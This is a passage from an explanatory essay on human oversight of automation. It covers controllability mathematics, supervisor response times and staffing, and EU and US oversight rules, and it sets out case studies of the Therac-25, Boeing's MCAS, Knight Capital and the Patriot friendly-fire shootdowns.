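where u is the operator's input, the matrix A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman's condition is that the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] must have rank n, which means that it has n independent columns.

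Two identical tanks that share one inlet fail this test. Suppose each receives the same inflow u and drains in proportion to its level, at a rate k:

dx₁/dt = −kx₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −kx₂ + u

Here B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (−k, −k). The second is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1, while control of both levels requires 2. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the inflow, so the operator cannot affect the difference between the levels. If k is 0.1 per minute and the levels start at 60 and 40 centimetres, the difference will fall from 20 centimetres to about 7 in ten minutes, whatever the operator does. Filling one tank while the other stays empty would take a second valve, however skilled or attentive the operator is. A supervisor with a single command for a fleet of identical machines has the same problem, since "stop all" cannot stop only the faulty ones.

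A supervisor needs enough feedback to work out what state the system is in, a requirement engineers call observability. If a gauge shows only the total amount of water in two tanks, the operator cannot tell whether they are level or one is overflowing while the other runs dry.

In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási extended the test to large networks. They calculated how many parts of a network need an independent input, and called these parts driver nodes. Their method needs only a map of which parts affect which. It selects as many links as possible without any two starting at the same part or ending at the same part. Every part without a selected link pointing to it needs its own input. A chain of eleven parts needs one driver node, because a signal at the start can reach every other part. A hub that feeds ten separate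 parts needs ten, because only one of its links can be selected. They calculated that controlling some gene regulation networks would require separate inputs to about 80% of the parts, while some social networks would need far fewer.

Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that the calculation left out what each part does by itself. Most real parts change on their own, as a tank does when it drains. Cowan and colleagues showed that once the model includes these changes, a single input signal fed to the right parts can in principle control nearly any network.

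The tanks show why this objection has merit but should not reassure a supervisor much. If one tank drained even slightly faster than the other, the pair would pass Kalman's test. But the operator would need huge, precisely timed flows to drive the levels apart, and an inlet cannot remove water. The test also shows only whether the operator can reach a state, not whether they can stay there. Cowan and colleagues concluded that how close a system is to being uncontrollable matters more than whether it passes.

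Under the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. With 12 such disturbances and only 3 responses, there will be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, so the controller cannot always produce the desired one. A supervisor who can only approve or reject has two responses, which would leave at least six outcomes for the same 12 disturbances.

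The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Where stopping is safe, a stop button is useful because it breaks this assumption. Pressing it leads to the same harmless outcome, a stopped system, for many different faults.

This mathematics treats the supervisor as a source of signals that never gets bored or tired. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that fit people better. An overseer needs causal power to change the outcome, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the available remedies), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to Leveson's means of action, epistemic access corresponds to her model and feedback, and fitting intentions correspond to her goal. Self-control has no counterpart in the equations. The paper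 gives the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

A supervisor's intentions can't be taken for granted either. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds that the job should let overseers develop mastery and see their contribution as meaningful, which might have helped at that plant.

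### Time and staffing

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor with good controls may be too late. Intervention works only if

detection + understanding + decision + action + signal delay < time to harm

The signal delay includes the time for information to reach the supervisor and the time for the command to travel back. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody on Earth could have restarted the Mars Polar Lander's engines before it hit the surface.

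Whether a supervisor can act in time depends heavily on how much time the situation allows. Suppose a remote helper takes 2 seconds to notice an alert from a driverless car, 5 to understand the camera picture, 1 to decide and 1 to send a command, with half a second of delay each way. The total of 10 seconds is quick enough if the car has stopped in front of a fire station and an engine will need to leave in a minute, but too slow if the car is 2 seconds from hitting a pedestrian. In experiments, the time people take to resume control varies greatly with the task.

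Bainbridge based a design rule on how much time operators have to respond to a failure. If they can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. Bainbridge held that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the harm would be unacceptable. For failures in between, thoroughly practised emergency actions can give operators time to think. Designers can also delay the harm, for instance by making a car drive more slowly.

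When one person supervises many machines, the time a machine spends waiting for that person also matters. If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every two hours, they generate 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes. That occupies about 8 helpers at any moment, or one for every 120 vehicles. If each vehicle instead needs one minute of help every five minutes, the fleet occupies 200 helpers, or one for every 5 vehicles.

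These figures are averages, so a company that hired only that many helpers would keep its vehicles waiting. Under a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length, about three-quarters of the vehicles in the first example would have to wait if there were 9 helpers, and the average delay across all requests would be more than a minute. With 12 helpers, the average delay would fall to about 3 seconds.

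The model assumes that the vehicles get into difficulty independently. But a power cut that puts out the traffic signals might lead many of Waymo's cars to ask for help at once. If all 1,000 vehicles in the model did so, 12 helpers would need 83 minutes to answer them, and even 200 would need five. A fleet's ordinary rate of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many staff it needs for a shared failure.

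### Where someone can intervene

Some safeguards do not depend on a person reacting in time. Intervention points fall into five classes, which differ mainly in how they affect the need for a timely reaction.

| Intervention point | Example | Who must react in time? | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before use | A car that can drive only in certain streets | Nobody | Someone must foresee the danger |
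| Approval | An AI agent that waits before it deletes files | Nobody, unless waiting does harm | People approve without checking |
| Interruption | A driver who takes the wheel | The supervisor | The supervisor notices too late, or stopping is unsafe |
| Independent override | A separate switch that cuts the power if a machine overheats | The device | It may share a fault with the main system |
| Undoing | Restoring deleted files from a backup | Someone, before the harm becomes permanent | Some harm is permanent at once |

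Limits on a system matter most when its supervisor cannot know what it will do next. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. It recommends combining supervision with limits on the weapon's targets, operating time and area, and with control of the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out. A one-hour limit works even if the radio link fails, as long as the weapon's own timer still works. But whoever sets the limit has to know how quickly civilians might enter the area.

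Requiring approval removes the supervisor's deadline because the machine waits for an answer, but this delays the action. Being able to undo an action extends the deadline until the damage becomes permanent. A company that keeps a week of backups has up to a week to discover that an agent deleted the wrong files. There is no such period for a missile strike or an email already sent to a customer.

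A supervisor can intervene in smaller ways than an emergency stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while small children walk past, take over the steering to protect the roots of a tree, or tell the software to turn further away from the tree this once. In each case the automation resumes afterwards. This gives the supervisor more than one response, as Ashby's law requires, and some practice. Herrmann adds that people who have to intervene routinely should reconfigure or replace the system. By that standard, the fleet that needs 200 helpers needs better software more than additional staff.

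An independent override suits failures that happen too fast for people to respond to. An interlock is the simplest kind, but it gives little protection against a bad reading if it uses the same sensor as the main controller. Trials of stopping devices show how well particular designs work.

### What regulators require of overseers

Two prominent rules turn these ideas into obligations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some uses in hiring, credit and policing but no military ones. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". For certain systems that identify people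 from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed the second date by a year (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

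Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of what Leveson's control loop requires. It calls for a way to halt the system "in a safe state", which matters because halting can itself be dangerous. But it sets no response time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, requiring only that oversight be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but not that they be shown to resist it.

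The US military's equivalent is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It was first issued in November 2012, and as of March 2026 the latest version was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement (Gallego, 2026).

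The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which an update may since have replaced, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force (GovConWire, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*). Those who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

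The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human judgement can therefore come earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to use a weapon. That may be reasonable for defence against incoming missiles, when there is no time to approve each strike, but it relies heavily on the commander's ability to predict what the weapon will encounter. Article 14 focuses more on what an overseer can do while the system is running.

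### Do such policies work?

Ben Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight protect anyone. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

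Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because having an official sign off on every output technically satisfies the rule. When people have discretion over a system's outputs, they do use it, but often badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had advised releasing. The policies that called for meaningful oversight did not define it, and the components they suggested were either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

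Green's second complaint is that a nominal overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong. This is unfair if the person lacked the power or knowledge to prevent the harm, because they would not meet Sterz and colleagues' requirements for moral responsibility.

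Sterz and colleagues read the evidence less pessimistically. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and research into what helps them do so. In one design, the machine produces a set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person decides only if the set has more than one answer. On some tasks, people did better choosing from such a set than choosing freely. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

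The reply limits Green's conclusion more than it refutes it. The four conditions describe an effective overseer but do not show that a particular police officer or remote operator meets them. However, much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which the overseer cannot check at the time. Someone who sees on camera that a car has stopped on a railway crossing has an easier judgement to make, but less time to make it.

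Green would keep human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. Applied to robotaxis, this would require a company planning one helper for every 120 cars to show beforehand that helpers with that workload could deal with the failures they were expected to catch, including when all the cars call at once.

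## Accidents with simple, fixed-rule systems

Rules that fit into a sentence or two have led to some of the best-documented disasters in medicine, aviation and finance, and in war they injure people every day. Of the four cases below, only the anti-personnel mine is simple as a whole. The other three were larger systems in which one short piece of logic caused the harm, and most of their operators did not know it was there.

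### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine's trigger responds only to weight, so a child sets it off just as a soldier would, and the mine keeps working after the war ends. Some mines still in the ground date from the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, or about 19 a day. That was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity MAG. The count comes from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was known.

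These totals include casualties from unexploded ordnance (shells and bombs that did not go off when fired or dropped) as well as from pressure triggers. Children often pick up explosives because they mistake them for toys, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The previous year's edition of Landmine Monitor, *Major Findings* (2025), attributes 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to improvised mines that their victims set off, and 1,540 to factory-made anti-personnel mines. Together these make up 58% of the total, and the same share of the 2025 figure would be about 4,000 people.

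The civilian share of mine casualties also doesn't show how often a mine hits the wrong person. Armies have reasons to keep quiet about their own losses, so the count may miss many soldiers. Nobody records what the people who laid the mines intended. If a fighter mined a path to keep villagers off it, a villager's death there was not a failure in Scharre's sense.

Syria had 1,602 casualties in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. ABC News links the rise to civilians returning home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. The mines' triggers worked as they had during the war, but different people were now walking over them. A soldier who laid one of these mines could have predicted how it would respond to a footstep, but not who would step on it.

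Once someone has stepped on a mine, it is too late to intervene. Before that, commanders can decide not to lay mines, and people can fence off or clear mined ground. Some mines also switch themselves off after a set time or on a remote command. Clearance is slow. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that 22 members of the treaty banning these mines cleared 388.3 square kilometres of mined land in 2025, 18% less than in 2024.

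Five European countries have left the treaty, citing their security, and one of them, Poland, plans to acquire nearly 15 million mines. By comparison, treaty members reported destroying at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines while clearing land in 2024. Poland may keep most of its mines in storage, where they would endanger few civilians. But the decision to lay them would be the last dependable chance to control whom they hurt.

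### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only 11. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

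The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. The danger was that the strong beam might come on with the target out of the way. On an older model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. The manufacturer, AECL, did not duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

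The company's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the form. The screen said that the beam was ready. Her quick correction had set off a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once:

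1. When the operator first completed the form, the software recorded that data entry was finished.
2. One task read the mode, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator changed the mode to electrons during those 8 seconds. The task was supposed to watch for edits while it waited, but because of a programming error it did so only during the first of several delays.
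4. Another task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Nothing in the software compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

In effect, the faulty logic used the values on the form once it was complete, and could not detect that the operator was still editing them. The fault appeared only when the operator typed fast, as someone who had entered hundreds of prescriptions naturally would. After the accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault.

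The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the documentation explained only as a "dose input 2" error, and displayed a dose that was far too low. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was getting up to look for help when the second dose hit him, and he died five months later.

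The best opportunity to intervene came between the centre's two accidents. Its physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL saying that it knew of no other overdoses, though the company already knew about an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose that killed him within three weeks. This time Hager took the machine out of use and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction at will.

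Leveson and Turner trace a later overdose, in Yakima, Washington, to a different fault, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. A zero meant that the position of the equipment in the beam's path did not need checking, so the software skipped the check if the operator pressed a key at the exact moment the counter was at zero.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the first bug on a Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the same bug that had killed people in Texas. On the Therac-20, protective circuits stopped the beam from turning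 on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other respects, but the Therac-20 almost certainly did no harm because its protective circuits prevented the overdose, leaving blown fuses as evidence. Those circuits also hid the bug, so when AECL reused the Therac-20's routines for electron treatment, a programmer who looked only at that machine's injury record would have had no reason to distrust them. *The Therac-25* (Leveson), a 30-year retrospective, adds that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them. A software-controlled backup might not have saved the patients in Tyler if a similar mistake had affected it too.

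### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. Its rule applied when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds to push the nose down. If the pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds after the pilot released them and then acted again if the reading was still high.

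The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not recognise that the sensor was wrong. MCAS could also move the tail by more than 2.5 degrees in total, because it could act repeatedly. If a pilot undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the tail would shift a further 1 degree each time, or 4 degrees after four movements.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually used two cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. They then adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel and flew on to Jakarta. This was the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", one that moves without a command from the crew. Boeing had not described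 MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

Indonesia's final accident report (2019) found that the crew did not record their use of this procedure in the log. Mechanics worked on the symptoms the crew had recorded, and the aircraft flew again the next morning as flight 610. The new captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, but neither pilot used the cut-out. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

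The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by directing crews to use the cut-out procedure. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees just after take-off, while the other read about 15. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew used the cut-out switches about two minutes later. By then the tail was forcing the nose down, and the aircraft was going so fast that the crew could not turn the hand wheel against the air pressure on the tail. The flight data indicate that the electric trim later came back on. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

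Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised how Boeing tested this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that triggered the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to pick out the problem with the tail from several others.

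The assumption also justified the design. Boeing rated a false activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and that rating allowed the system to depend on a single sensor.

In its 2022 comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB argued that the software was only part of the explanation. It said that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft, and that the report included too little about the pilots' performance. The Bali flight shows that the procedure could work, but that crew had an extra pilot to help, and the other two crews who faced this failure did not get their passengers home. The procedure was a reasonable backup, but Boeing had treated it as good enough to make up for a missing sensor check.

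### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage whose software broke customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company describes an old function called Power Peg. Its rule was to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the code without retesting whether Power Peg would still stop.

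In July 2012, Knight installed new software on its servers to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code replaced Power Peg, an old function no longer in use, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, orders that reached this server started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

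Over the next 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, and the commission later fined it $12 million.

Knight's staff could have prevented this before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the trades had started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

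An enforced spending limit might have contained the damage. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but the software did not enforce it. In November 2010, six months after that year's flash crash, US regulators had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls of this kind.

### Are simple systems safer because they are predictable?

The case for simple systems is that people can predict what they will do. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2019) distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing what will result. A mine is almost perfectly predictable in the narrow sense but hardly predictable in the broad sense, because the outcome depends on who walks past. *Navigating the Minefield*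 (Bell, 2025) treats anti-personnel mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons, which raise the same problems of control and of telling civilians from soldiers.

In the other three cases, even narrow predictability was missing for the people who needed it.

| System | Did its operator know the rule? | How the harm could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | One explosion per mine, possibly decades later |
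| Therac-25 | No | Another overdose each time the operator resumed treatment |
| MCAS | Not before the first crash | Repeated nose-down movements until the crew cut the power |
| Knight's Power Peg | No, Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier | About 1,500 trades a second until staff stopped it |

People can predict what a rule will do only if they know that it exists and is running. Short rules are easy to lose track of inside a large program, as Knight found. If a system counts as simple only when a trained user can state all its rules, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX were not simple, and a defender of simplicity could fairly argue that their accidents are evidence against hidden rules more than simple ones.

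Some of the rules were also too simple for their task. An angle of 75 degrees is impossible for an airliner that has just taken off normally, and the second sensor on flight 302 showed a believable figure. A slightly more complicated rule that compared the two sensors and did nothing if they disagreed would probably have prevented both crashes. Boeing's redesign of MCAS includes this comparison, limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to override it by pulling on the column.

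That redesign illustrates an advantage of simple rules: people can usually find the flaw afterwards and say what would correct it. Hager and the operator found theirs by practising at a keyboard. The ICRC points out that users of many machine-learning systems, by contrast, cannot work out how the system reached its output. But understanding a flaw does not remove it. People still lay new mines, even though they have understood what is wrong with the trigger for as long as mines have existed.

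The harm a simple rule can do depends largely on what happens when it acts at the wrong time. The protective circuits on the Therac-20 also followed a fixed rule and used no information about the patient or the prescription. Tripping them by mistake only delayed treatment, whereas someone may lose a leg when a mine goes off by mistake. A simple rule, like a stop button, is a good safeguard when its action is harmless, as cutting off a radiation beam usually is. A system that pushes an airliner's nose down should require much stronger evidence of danger before it acts.

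These four cases cannot show how often simple systems fail. The mine figures come closest to a full count, but they cover casualties, not the number of mines in the ground. Investigators of the other three cases had no reason to count the fuses, relief valves and door switches that worked on the same days. Even the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients in Tyler before its first serious accident there. The Therac-20's safeguards had been working since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, and Borger learned what they had been preventing only because he had heard about the Therac-25 accidents.

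## Accidents with automation under human supervision

The operators of the Therac-25 and the first crew to face MCAS did not know which rule was acting on their machine. In other accidents, people knew that automation was doing part of the work and were responsible for stopping it if it went wrong. Two of the best-documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

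The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded it to intercept ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

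Several things had gone wrong before that minute began:

1. The criteria in Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have fitted the known threat from Iraq.
2. The Tornado did not answer Patriot's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge. Its transponder had passed a check before the flight, but its power supply had probably failed without setting off a cockpit warning.
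3. Nobody had loaded the battery's equipment with the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, but they may have made no difference. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered either challenge.

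A human in the loop approved this shot. The crew checked the Patriot computer's classification of the track as a missile by looking for an IFF response. But the computer had already used the lack of a response to make that classification, so the crew counted the same evidence twice.

Waiting would have been a better check. The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

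### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A battery could then pick out a target but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. UPI (2003) reported that White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots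 was one of his top concerns.

US Central Command gave a different account of the error in a summary included in a news report held by the AI Incident Database. According to that summary, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and notified the coordination centre, which made the same mistake. The difference affects the remedy, because better recognition of aircraft might have prevented the error that Central Command describes but could not have removed a false track caused by interference.

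Keeping the launchers on standby was an improvised safeguard that depended on everyone remembering that it was preventing the batteries from firing automatically. While the launchers were on standby, an order that normally meant "prepare" also meant "fire". The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A safeguard that required consent to fire at a particular track would not have had this flaw.

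### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion, two of which (18%) were friendly aircraft. The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. *Machine Failing* gives a higher rate, three incidents in 12 engagements, because it also counts a US F-16 pilot's destruction of a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. In that incident, Patriot did not fire and nobody was hurt.

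The same two shootdowns look rare when set against the traffic. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down one for every 20,500. The board put the deployment at about 60 batteries, and estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. (The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 54 batteries.)

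Both figures can be right because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Suppose each friendly flight has a 1 in 20,500 chance of being fired on, and every enemy missile is fired on.

| Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Expected wrong shots | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 410,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

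The share of wrong shots therefore depends on the war as well as the weapon. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. Eleven shots are also too few to measure the share well, since with two errors it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

### An all-or-none mode

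Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the main problem was that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-none. It had few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence an engagement while leaving the rest to the computer. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be at risk. In its first instructions for Patriot, the Army told operators not to use the automatic mode.

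That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles gave the Army confidence in it. But Patriots had also fired at false targets during that war, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon history. In 1992 Hawley drafted *The Human Side of Automation*, the report on air-defence crews that he and two colleagues published in 2005. An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns told him that the draft had predicted everything that happened.

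In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) blames the system's design, a culture of "trusting the system without question", training built on rote drills, and a habit of putting inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the operators' training did not include this information. He calls the design approach "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators.

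The all-or-none mode explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have intervened, because they decided whether to launch, but they lacked the information and training to make that decision well.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, so the new rule was never tested against a real missile, and Hawley notes that there is often too little time to ask permission. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Training changed less, and after a 2013 test the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that it still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

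### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because the technology is similar but the Army and Navy use it differently.

| | Army Patriot in 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies a target | Mainly the computer | Several sailors, even when automatic functions are on |
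| Automatic functions | Mostly all-or-none | Separate settings for IFF checks, identification, clutter and firing |
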